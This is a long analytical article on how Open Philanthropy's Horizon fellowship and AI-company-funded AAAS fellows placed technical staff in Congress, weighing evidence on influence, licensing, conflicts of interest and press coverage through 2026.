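Nobody disputes that the tie existed. Horizon published its fellows' biographies on its website, which is how Bordelon knew that one of them had come to the Senate straight from OpenAI. The amount of money was less clear. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, would not say how much it had spent on fellows since the first $3 million, saying the figure was still "in flux". Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy.

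### Whether Horizon chose people for their beliefs

Spokespeople for both organisations told Bordelon that neither screens applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. However, Bordelon found a Google document, last updated by Open Philanthropy staff in August 2022, which included people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts" among the candidates the fellowship would consider. Open Philanthropy also said there that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation". Horizon's own page about the fellowship did not contain the passage on catastrophic risks when Bordelon checked it in 2023.

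Read narrowly, the document does not contradict the denial. A person can be interested in catastrophic risks and still think them unlikely, and a programme that welcomes such people need not reject anyone else. But prospective applicants in 2022 could see which interest the funder had singled out, and those already worried about an AI catastrophe had more reason to feel invited. A programme can end up with a like-minded group this way without asking applicants what they believe.

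The document fits less well with Levine's denial that Open Philanthropy played "an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". Telling the public what sort of candidate a programme wants is part of recruiting, even if other people read the applications. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that he ran the project independently from the beginning, so he may have written the passage himself. That would make the denial more accurate, but it would also mean that the programme's director described its ideal applicants partly in terms of his funder's interests.

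Later evidence on the fellows' views is mixed. An effective-altruist opportunities board filed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under the cause area "Global catastrophic risks". The board chose that label, but it suggests that people in the movement still see the fellowship as a way to work on their cause. But in late 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quoted an anonymous person close to Horizon who had socialised with the fellows and found a wide range of opinion among them, including scepticism about effective altruism. Some fellows have also published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against overly burdensome regulation.

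The published essays are the better evidence because anyone can read them, but a few dissenters tell us little about the typical fellow. To learn more, outsiders would need to know what the fellows thought before they applied and how the rejected applicants differed from them, and they have seen neither.

### What the fellows did in their offices

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was preparing AI legislation with three other senators, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each of those three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did two committees with a large role in AI legislation and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing system for advanced AI with his Republican colleague Josh Hawley. Bordelon asked each office what its fellow did.

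| Office | Fellow's field | The office's account in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Martin Heinrich (Democrat, New Mexico) | AI | Heinrich decides policy; the fellow always works under senior staff |
| Senator Mike Rounds (Republican, South Dakota) | AI | No reply |
| Senator Todd Young (Republican, Indiana) | Biosecurity | The fellow has limited involvement in AI policy and focuses more on Young's role on a national biotechnology commission |
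| Senator Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) | AI; previously at OpenAI | Blumenthal makes his own decisions; no answer on whether the fellow works on licensing |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee has since hired the fellow full time |
| House Science Committee | AI | The fellow works under policy staff on the committee's priorities, including innovation and competitiveness |

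A press officer is unlikely to admit that a foundation's fellow wrote the senator's policy, and senators have the final say even on bills drafted entirely by staff, so the general assurances don't carry much weight. The more detailed replies are more useful. Young's fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, which weakens the suggestion that Schumer had three AI advisers around him, although critics would answer that Open Philanthropy also cares about engineered pandemics. The Commerce Committee's fellow worked mostly on a chip manufacturing and scientific research act that had already become law in August 2022, when Open Philanthropy was still describing the candidates it hoped to attract.

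Some fellows also appear to have been close to the drafting. Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues". Photographs from the Senate's AI Insight Forum in September 2023, a closed meeting of senators, company heads and researchers, show at least two Horizon fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich. Blumenthal's refusal to discuss his fellow's work is the most awkward reply, because the fellow had just left one of the big companies that critics thought the licensing proposal would help.

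Congressional fellows generally do this kind of work, whoever pays them. Levine and Zwetsloot both gave TechCongress, a technology fellowship, as a comparison. In Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), one TechCongress fellow describes working on a broadband bill and helping to write an antitrust report, and another helped a Senate committee with proposals for renewing a research programme for small businesses. It would be odd if Horizon's fellows had written nothing. But the first TechCongress fellow also learned that rank and committee seats in Congress "matter more than whether or not you have good ideas".

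Bordelon had no drafts, emails or accounts from colleagues to show that a fellow changed a particular bill. Licensing also had other advocates who did not need a fellow's help. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to license advanced AI. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, emailed a licensing proposal to several people in the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group, and claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff of both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet because, RAND later explained, it was not final. Hawley backed the licensing plan as much as Blumenthal did, but Bordelon did not link him to Horizon.

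Alstott's email is better evidence of an attempt to influence Congress than anything Bordelon found about the fellows, because it names a policy and the people who received it. It also shows that the same funder could reach Congress through a think tank it supported, without placing anyone in an office.

Zwetsloot said that fellows had also audited AI tools for equity, studied technology infrastructure in Africa and looked at biotechnology research in Russia, and that one had helped the health department run its programme of free Covid tests and masks. He chose these examples, so they may not be typical, but auditing AI for equity is the kind of work on present harms that critics feared the fellows would push aside.

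### Who would gain from licensing

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to licensing because only some companies could cope with it. A licence brings legal, testing and paperwork costs, which a large company can spread over more revenue. She feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would help entrench a few leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, agreed, and thought any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would give today's leaders an advantage.

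Levine replied that such rules would burden rich companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers, whose systems are too weak for the rules to apply.

The two sides were partly talking about different companies. Suppose a licence costs $10 million a year. That is 1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion, and half of revenue for a start-up that takes in $20 million. If the rule covers only the most powerful models, as Levine assumed, the start-up pays nothing until it tries to build a model as powerful as the leader's. It then has to find the whole $10 million, probably before the new model has earned anything. Levine's argument therefore holds for small developers, who would be better off than the giants, while Raji's holds for the companies most likely to become the giants' rivals. The size of the effect depends on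 where Congress sets the threshold and how much the licence costs, neither of which was settled in October 2023.

In June 2023 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had tweeted that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". He agreed with Raji about the economics, but his tweet weakens the charge about motive. Moskovitz held shares in Anthropic, so if he had wanted licensing for the sake of those shares, he would have been promoting a policy that one of the company's founders publicly opposed. Altman, the head of OpenAI, did want licensing, but Open Philanthropy had supported OpenAI with a grant that gave it no claim on the company's profits.

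Clark's opposition doesn't settle whether Anthropic would benefit from licensing, since a company can benefit from a rule its founders dislike, and Anthropic's spokespeople declined to discuss its policy goals on the record. Still, the evidence of a benefit is weaker than the evidence of the tie. Critics made a plausible case that licensing would help the leading companies as a group, but they had much less evidence that Open Philanthropy supported it for that reason.

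### The conflict-of-interest complaint

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight thought fellows should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on any subject where their backers could conceivably gain. He described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That phrase fits the fellow who had come from OpenAI better than it fits the others, whose salaries came from a charitable funder. Zwetsloot answered that some former company staff are quite critical of their old employers because of what they saw there.

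Horizon says it will not take money from anyone who appears to want to use the fellowship to influence "specific policy outcomes", and Zwetsloot told Bordelon that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". This rule would exclude a donor who wanted a vote on a certain bill. It does much less about a donor who wants Congress to take a certain danger seriously, because that donor need not ask for anything once the right sort of people are applying. Stretton's wider standard would cover that case, along with many ordinary fellowships.

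David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned with disclosure. He thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the leading AI companies. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign-policy experts in congressional offices through a foundation that only appeared independent.

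The comparison is fair about the risk, since lawmakers would want to know who was behind such a foundation. It is less fair about Horizon's conduct, because AIPAC lobbies for particular votes and Horizon takes no positions. Open Philanthropy had also described the fellowship on its own website, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide it. Skaggs's remedy, "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from", applies whether or not anyone meant to conceal anything. It would also close the gap in the Senate's forms, on which a fellow could name Horizon and leave out Open Philanthropy.

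Levine and Zwetsloot answered the complaint partly by pointing to TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which also pay for technology fellows in Congress. Both are good comparisons but not fully independent of Horizon. It has given TechCongress $240,000 and the association $150,000, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Impala's profile of its grants.

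### The grants to CSET and CNAS

Open Philanthropy gave far more to think tanks than to Horizon. It gave CSET $97 million in two grants, and Bordelon reported that it provided almost all of CSET's funding. CSET's spokesperson, Tessa Baker, said only that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, later worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and then became head of RAND. Matheny's successor at CSET, Dewey Murdick, testified alongside Alstott to a Senate panel on long-term AI risks in September 2023. Horizon also paid for fellows at CSET, so Open Philanthropy's money reached CSET through Horizon as well.

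Baker said that CSET had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers concentrated on harms that AI already causes. Even if CSET had that discretion in every project, relying on one dominant donor could affect its choices without any interference from Open Philanthropy, because it would have to think about whether the donor would renew its funding. An outsider could look for this effect by comparing the subjects CSET chose with those of a similar centre that had many funders, but neither Bordelon nor CSET offered that comparison.

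The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy, had received several smaller grants from Open Philanthropy for work on the dangers of advanced AI. One, in 2020, went specifically to the work of Paul Scharre, who has since advocated licensing. This sequence is consistent with the suspicion that the money helped to produce his opinion, but equally consistent with Open Philanthropy having chosen a researcher who was already moving towards it. CNAS's spokesperson replied that it takes no institutional positions and accepts money from a broad range of sources if the purpose suits its mission. The lack of institutional positions doesn't do much to answer the charge, which concerned one researcher's position, because CNAS leaves its researchers free to take their own.

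### The follow-up on effective-altruist culture

Politico returned to the subject on 30 December 2023 with *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a long article about effective altruists in Washington. In it, observers described a group house in the north-west of the city, a tendency toward polyamorous relationships, and a typical member who was white, male and vegan and ran marathons. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, called the movement a "cult" and thought one could recognise its members by their habit of going by three initials, as Sam Bankman-Fried did.

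Politico did not connect any living arrangement to a bill, a hiring decision or a piece of advice, so none of this is evidence of influence over policy. Housemates may well share opinions, though, and a close social circle can help its members find jobs. The remarks may have hurt the movement's reputation more than the financial reporting did, since the word "cult" is much easier to remember than a chain of grants. The article's point about who the movement attracts is more relevant to policy. A group of mostly white men from privileged backgrounds may give too little thought to harms that fall mainly on other people, and some Black lawmakers were suspicious for that reason.

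The most serious claim concerned Connell's time at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which Open Philanthropy has funded extensively. She said her superiors had repeatedly pressed researchers to concentrate on "global catastrophic biological risks", even if that meant neglecting other topics, and that they did so explicitly to win future grants. If she was right, money was changing what researchers studied, a stronger finding than anything in the October report about Horizon.

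The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated the first grant, in 2016, and that it did not work on existential threats. But Connell had spoken of catastrophic risks, and a pandemic can be catastrophic without threatening human survival, so the denial about existential threats did not address her point. The centre's better defence is that its work long predated the grant. The claim also comes from one former researcher, and it concerned biology and had little bearing on AI. The centre said it had held only one recent meeting on AI and biotechnology, which Open Philanthropy had not funded.

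Several other researchers spoke only anonymously, and at least two of them feared retaliation from groups that funded their organisations. Their fear is evidence that a single funder had become hard to criticise in a small field, though the article reports no retaliation. One researcher called the spread of staff "an epic infiltration". Another argued, more modestly and more believably, that policymakers came to treat existential risk as likely because they kept hearing about it.

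The same article contains evidence that the campaign was struggling. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, had heard rumours that lawmakers found the movement's members arrogant and its requests too large. The anonymous researcher who described the effect of repetition also thought that alarming talk lost its force after a meeting or two unless it came with a practical request. In the article's only lobbying scene, a director at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, pressed Representative Ted Lieu to restrict open-source models, but he would not commit himself. She was not a congressional fellow. These details are in tension with the article's opening claim that the movement was "dominating" Washington's approach to AI.

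Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, argued in a written reply that concern about catastrophe did not mean dismissing other research, that data on disasters that have not happened will always be limited, and that people had called his organisation's work on pandemics speculative before Covid. The pandemic example is a good reason not to treat "speculative" as meaning "false", but it doesn't show that the AI risks are real. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of the movement, defended its sincerity. He thought Washington could deal with present and future risks together, but he also called questions about racial bias in facial recognition a "major distraction", the attitude Raji had complained about.

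### How the story changed in retelling

Four days after the October report, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) retold it for readers of a Fortune newsletter. Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was wielding influence "covertly", a word Bordelon had not used. She attributed the operation to "Silicon Valley forces" and described what Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spend on lobbying. A reader could easily conclude that technology companies paid the fellows, though she did not say so. She left out the replies from Horizon, Open Philanthropy and the congressional offices. AI companies were paying for some fellows in Congress at the time, but through a different programme.

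The New American, a conservative magazine, stated that impression outright, attributing the fears about AI to "deep-pocketed companies" that wanted policies good for their profits. It also misreported the $5.2 million grant to the Center for AI Safety as $5.2 billion. That would have been more than a quarter of Moskovitz's fortune, which Politico had put at nearly $19 billion.

The magazine made a smaller but more important change to Raji's argument. She had worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy could help lock in the power of the leading companies. The magazine reported her as contending that Open Philanthropy wants licensing because it would lock in that power, which turned a prediction about a policy's effects into an accusation about motive. The magazine did not mention Levine's argument that licensing would burden the large companies, or Clark's opposition to licensing.

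Lazzaro and The New American also repeated Politico's mistake about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and the Washington Examiner was still repeating it two years later.

### Horizon by 2026

In early 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was preparing 35 more, its largest group so far. TechCongress had placed 140 people in roughly eleven years, all in Congress, whereas Horizon also places fellows in federal agencies and think tanks. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, together fewer than one in five of Horizon's placements, though its count may leave out committees. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship* (2026) lists some of the other hosts, including the Commerce and State departments and the Foundation for American Innovation, a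 think tank where Hammond and one of the critics in Politico's December article worked.

According to the same call for applicants, over 90 percent of former fellows moved into full-time policy or government jobs. The figure for TechCongress is about two-thirds, including nonprofit jobs. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors from when Horizon had placed just over 50 people, gave a figure of 100 percent for fellows who had finished. Founders Pledge treated this as a success, which it is if the aim is to bring technical people into government. Critics see it as extending the influence beyond the fellowship. Once an office hires a former fellow, the public pays the salary and the disclosure rules for outside sponsors no longer apply.

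According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, tax filings record $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. The largest was $11.8 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The National Philanthropic Trust gave $7.5 million and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $6.5 million. Both hold money for donors who recommend where it should go but need not be named, so the original source of these grants is hard to identify.

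Moskovitz and Tuna therefore provided at least 39 percent of the total. If the money from the other two organisations was also theirs, the share would be about 86 percent. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its many donors "span the ideological spectrum", which could be true at either figure. According to the funding directory fundsforNGOs, Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money. This policy rules out donations from OpenAI or Anthropic, but not from people who own shares in them.

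Horizon's yearly accounts can mislead if read alone. Cause IQ lists its total revenue for 2023 as $4.35 million, much less than the grant from Good Ventures that year. This is probably because a charity can record several years' funding when it is promised, while a foundation reports a grant when it pays. Horizon also earned about $419,000 from investments in 2023, so it probably had several million dollars in reserve and did not depend on immediate payments from any donor.

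By late 2025 the criticism had moved from licensing to export controls, the rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner found that one fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a fellow, and in August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would let American customers buy the best chips before foreign customers. While the fellow was there, Banks's office had drafted letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about the chipmaker Nvidia and China. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

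This is better evidence on policy than Bordelon had in 2023, because the fellows' own profiles on Horizon's website mention the work. But it doesn't show that the policy would have been different without them. Many national security conservatives wanted tighter chip controls for reasons unrelated to effective altruism, and a Republican senator who distrusted China hardly needed a fellow to suggest the idea. It is also less clear who would benefit than it was with licensing. Banks's bill would give American AI developers, including Anthropic, first access to chips, but Altman had argued that American companies were not short of them, and Nvidia would be less free to sell abroad. The newspaper still reused Stretton's 2023 remark about the AI industry inserting its staff into Congress, without saying that the remark was two years old and concerned a different policy.

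In 2026 the charge spread well beyond Horizon. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the Trump administration was attacking the movement and that critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI risk. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* accused the movement's funders and researchers of coordinating that summer's calls to slow AI development. Some of the links in the article were grants, but others were as slight as an account on an effective-altruist forum and a talk the account's owner had given at one of the movement's conferences ten years earlier.

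## Congress: fellows paid for by Microsoft, Google and other AI companies

Like Horizon, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a nonprofit scientific society that has run policy fellowships for 50 years, was putting AI specialists into Senate offices in the autumn of 2023. On 3 December, seven weeks after his report on Horizon, Brendan Bordelon wrote in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that five AI companies were helping to pay for six fellows, whom AAAS had chosen and placed. Unlike Horizon's donors, these companies sold the technology that the senators were thinking of regulating.

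### How AAAS set up its AI fellowship

The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and was also a strategic adviser to OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023 he told Sudip Parikh, the head of AAAS, that its next class of fellows would not start until September 2024, which would leave Congress without specialists during the debate on AI legislation. Parikh agreed to recruit a separate "rapid response cohort" at once. Mundie then wrote to friends, many of whom ran AI companies. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35 percent of the money. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest, including a small sum from Mundie.

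AAAS emailed its call for applicants on 21 July. Applications were due on 5 August and the fellowships started on 1 September. Ahearn (2023), in *Urgent*, forwarded the call to a mailing list of linguistic anthropologists because she thought some of them might qualify. AAAS wanted economists, psychologists and political scientists as well as computer scientists, and did not require a doctorate. But a two-week deadline favours people who have the right contacts and can leave a job at short notice. AAAS did not say in the email who was paying for the fellowships.

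Julia MacKenzie, AAAS's chief program officer, said that none of the companies could influence who became a fellow or which office a fellow joined. Four of the five companies said the same, and Microsoft declined to comment. Mundie said he had acted entirely on his own initiative. These denials may all be true, but they concern the choice of fellows, and Mundie had already influenced AAAS's earlier decisions to recruit AI specialists at all, to send them to Congress, and to have them start that autumn. The five companies paid for the one group of fellows who would advise on rules for their own industry. None of them supported AAAS's main fellowship programme that year, and Google and OpenAI had never given it a grant before.

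Horizon also gave AAAS $150,000, which Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, described as "leftover general funds". This was probably more than the average company gave. If five companies provided 35 percent of the funding between them, they gave 7 percent each on average, which would exceed Horizon's contribution only if the programme cost more than $2.1 million, or about $350,000 per fellow. A critic could see the payment as a sign that the philanthropic network and the industry were working together. It also fits Horizon's stated aim of getting more technical people into government, since AAAS chose the fellows.

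Of the six fellows, five had doctorates and two had worked for large technology companies. Most of their hosts said little. A spokesperson for Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, said that nobody should doubt he would "stand up to industry and special interests". Richard Blumenthal's office had given a similar assurance, equally hard to check, about its Horizon fellow.

### The two programmes side by side

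| | Horizon fellows | AAAS rapid-response fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Open Philanthropy at first; Horizon did not disclose its share in 2023 | Five AI companies, about 35 percent; the rest from foundations, individuals and nonprofits, including Horizon |
| Funder's interest | Preventing an AI catastrophe; Dustin Moskovitz also held shares in Anthropic | The companies' own products and sales |
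| Control over selection | Horizon chose the candidates and offices picked among them; a 2022 document invited people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks | AAAS chose the fellows; a Microsoft and OpenAI adviser proposed the programme |
| Offices in 2023 | Senators Heinrich, Rounds, Young and Blumenthal; the Senate Commerce and House Science committees; federal agencies and think tanks | Senators Heinrich, Rounds, Wyden, Cassidy and Kelly; the Senate Banking Committee |
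| Disclosure | Names and placements online; no current total for the funding | The companies' names and combined share; no figure for each company |
| Ethics experts' verdict | Tim Stretton: a conflict of interest; David Skaggs: an apparent attempt to mask the ties | Stretton: a conflict of interest |

Open Philanthropy listed early fellows and their placements on its website. One of them, Joseph Keller, had already been an AAAS fellow at the National Science Foundation, so the two programmes drew on some of the same people. Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, two of the senators working with Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had one fellow from Horizon and one from AAAS.

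Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, judged Horizon and the company-funded fellowships the same way, but his case against the companies was easier to make. He asked how people would feel if Bank of America or Chase paid for staff on the Banking Committee. The comparison is close but not exact, because the AAAS fellow on that committee worked on AI. A bank's interest in banking law is obvious, whereas Stretton's complaint about Horizon depended either on Moskovitz's shares or on treating a belief about risk as an interest.

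One of the Senate's two conflict-of-interest tests covers fellowships with one dominant source of money. It would not apply to the AAAS programme, because the five companies provided well under half of the money, even though they had a more obvious financial stake than Horizon's donors. It might apply to Horizon, which depended much more heavily on one couple. The other test is broader and could apply to both programmes.

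### TechCongress, Schmidt Futures and the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation

TechCongress, the oldest of the specialised technology fellowships in this dispute, started with money from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. By 2023 it had stopped taking corporate donations and relied on foundations. Its founder, Travis Moore, said that applicants who wanted to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency were "a red flag". The following year TechCongress advertised an *AI Safety Fellowship* in federal agencies, to help carry out President Biden's executive order on AI. The new fellowship doesn't quite contradict Moore, who had been talking about Congress, and one of its aims was to address the present risks of AI. But it suggests that even a cautious programme found the demand for AI staff hard to resist.

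Foundations have causes too. The Ford Foundation's *General support and core support for organizational strengthening* (2025) records a grant of $4.3 million to TechCongress over four years, and the Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists two grants of $450,000 under a heading that includes "Just Societies" and "Rights". Stretton's wider standard would therefore also cover TechCongress. But TechCongress's donors have a smaller financial stake than Microsoft in what Congress does about AI, and that is the better reason to treat them differently.

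Eric Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, indirectly paid other staff at the White House science office besides the chief of staff. According to Winters, the office's lawyers urged one employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded, so at least one government lawyer saw a problem before any journalist did. Schmidt had both financial and policy interests in AI, which critics usually discuss separately. He had invested in AI companies, including Rebellion Defense, which develops AI for the military. He also had firm views on policy and had chaired a federal commission that called for much more public spending on AI research.

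The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation was the most open about its sponsors. It described its technology fellows in the offices of Representatives Barbara Lee and Bennie Thompson as "presented by" Google and Facebook, respectively. Zach Graves, who ran the Foundation for American Innovation, thought such sponsorship was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, said they had no say in the choice of fellows or offices. If Graves was right, disclosing the sponsor is not enough to make a fellowship acceptable.

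### Whether the philanthropic fellows were singled out

Bordelon also investigated the companies. He found the AAAS arrangement within weeks of its launch, asked the Senate offices the same questions and went back to the same ethics expert. But the two stories did not get equal treatment afterwards.

The October headline, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, claimed a takeover that the reporting did not establish. The December headline made a narrower claim about who paid, which the article proved. The wording of the two articles differed less. Bordelon called Open Philanthropy's network a "sprawling web" in October, and in December he wrote that AAAS's new programme was "covered with AI industry fingerprints". His harshest language came on 30 December in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, where he called effective altruists a "small army", and he wrote no equivalent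 article about the habits and beliefs of Microsoft employees.

Follow-up coverage was also uneven. The *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles on Effective Altruism*, which a member of the forum LessWrong posted in early 2024, lists four stories by Bordelon on the philanthropic network in the last three months of 2023 and one on the company-paid fellows. He wrote a fifth on the network in February 2024, *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, after two nonprofits concerned with extinction risk had registered their first lobbyists. He also co-wrote at least one more on the industry side, an article on AI lobbyists in November 2023. About two weeks after the AAAS story, Schreckinger (2023) wrote in a Politico newsletter, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that much of the money in the debate came from wealthy backers of effective altruism.

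This is partly because two of the follow-ups were about the RAND Corporation, which had also received money from Open Philanthropy and had helped with the president's executive order. AAAS had six fellows and no comparable story for reporters to pursue. Officials reacted differently for the same reason. Some members of Congress objected to a federal grant for RAND, but Bordelon reported no lawmaker who objected to the companies' payments, and the senators who hosted AAAS fellows would have been criticising themselves if they had.

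*Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, a commentary by Technoskeptic, went further, arguing that news organisations favour the side that can help them survive and that Politico had concentrated on groups whose opponents outspent them by at least 200 to one. That ratio compares total spending, so it doesn't show that the companies had more fellows than Open Philanthropy. The claim of favouritism is also hard to reconcile with a December headline that named Google and Microsoft.

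Other outlets were more selective than Bordelon. In South Korea, Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* repeated the story about company funding, but the charge against Horizon lasted much longer. The Washington Examiner's 2025 article on Horizon reused Stretton's remark about industry staff in Congress but did not mention the AAAS fellows, whose salaries did come partly from the AI industry.

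The AAAS programme had continued in the meantime. Wood (2025) reported that AAAS chose six AI fellows for 2025–26 from more than 230 candidates and that one of them, Guenevere Chen, joined Senator Amy Klobuchar's office. Chen said her interviewers had included chief technology officers from companies. This shows that people from industry took part in the selection, but not that donors had begun to choose fellows, because Wood did not name the officers' employers or that year's funders. Critics would surely have noticed if Horizon's interviewers had come from Open Philanthropy.

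### Financial interest and shared worldview

One argument that company money is the worse problem is that a company's interest is specific and lasting. Microsoft earns more if AI rules are cheap to obey, whatever its employees think about the future of humanity. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Bordelon that technology companies had a "long track record" of trying to use their money to gain an unfair advantage. Fellows were also a small part of the industry's effort to influence policy. Public Citizen's *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted close to 700 technology-industry lobbyists working on AI in 2023. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, lawmakers and lobbyists attributed the lack of movement on AI legislation to the industry's slides and briefing papers. Such influence is hard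 to trace, because if no bill is written, there is no draft to compare with what a company wanted.

The case for worrying more about Open Philanthropy relies on coordination. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher, described the network as "so organized" and "so homogenous in their ideology". A senator who hears the same warning from a fellow, a think-tank report and a hearing witness might reasonably count three independent opinions. If one donor chose to support the people behind all three because they already held that opinion, she has learned less than she thinks. Most senators know roughly what Nvidia wants and can discount its advice, but they were less likely to know what linked a Horizon fellow to a RAND witness.

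The economist Robin Hanson said in Politico's end-of-year article that the money for AI fellows was "overwhelmingly lopsided" and that technologists who disagreed lacked "funding or organizations". His claim is hard to square with Politico's report four weeks earlier that five of the richest technology companies were paying for AI fellows. It was more accurate for critics such as Raji. Groups including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League had begun to work together on the harms AI already does, and held a briefing on Capitol Hill in September 2023, but Raji thought the other side far outmatched them.

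Company money can also promote a worldview. Mundie defended his fellowship by saying that good policy requires talking to "the people who actually are doing the stuff", not to people with opinions about it. This view favours the judgment of the companies' engineers over that of the people whom AI systems misidentify or reject. Still, the influence of a worldview calls for a different remedy from a financial conflict of interest. Fellows can stay away from bills that affect a sponsor's profits, but not from their own beliefs about which risks matter, and a rule against strong beliefs would exclude most people who know the subject. Disclosing who the funders are, and having enough funders with different views, would do more to limit that influence.

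### Why Congress depends on outside specialists

The critics and the fellowship programmes agreed that Congress was short of technical staff. From 1972 until 1995, Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment. Committee heads asked the office for studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, the office produced about 750 reports. It cost $22 million a year when Congress closed it during Newt Gingrich's campaign for smaller government.

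The loss left a gap that companies could fill. About ten years before he spoke to Bordelon, Moore was working for a congressman who needed a position on a cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions, so he asked a large technology company. Doing so made him "deeply uncomfortable", so he founded TechCongress. Fellows have solved the problem only partly, because they leave. Moore said two-thirds of his fellows wanted to stay in Congress, but just under a third could. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thought this turnover kept lawmakers from building lasting expertise.

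An aide to Senator Ron Wyden said the senator wanted Congress to pay for more permanent experts, which would "reduce the need for fellowships". Zwetsloot, too, hoped that programmes like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. Kosar's summary was "You get what you pay for". Graves estimates that a modern Office of Technology Assessment would cost about $100 million a year. Horizon's recorded grants from 2022 to 2024 came to about a tenth of what such an office would cost over three years. Funding fellowships is therefore a cheap way for a donor to put technical people near lawmakers, whatever the donor's reason.

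### Where Congress gets its AI expertise in 2026

Congress has rebuilt some of its technical capacity. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, its audit office, set up a science and technology team that has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Members' own offices have changed less. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, found that apparently no House member directly employed anyone who worked only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting the first, an AI fellow on his personal staff for the Congress that begins in January 2027.

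Outside programmes still supply much of the rest. TechCongress placed 15 technologists in 2026, and *Where They're Serving* mentions AI in the job descriptions of nine. Their hosts range from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat, to Eric Schmitt, a conservative Republican. AAAS has made its rapid-response group a regular part of its programme, now called the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI, and the Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) notes that AAAS also seeks nominees from industry. The Foundation for American Innovation trains conservative staff and takes more senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Its AI policy director, Samuel Hammond, says aides come to him knowing little more than that their boss "wants to do something on AI".

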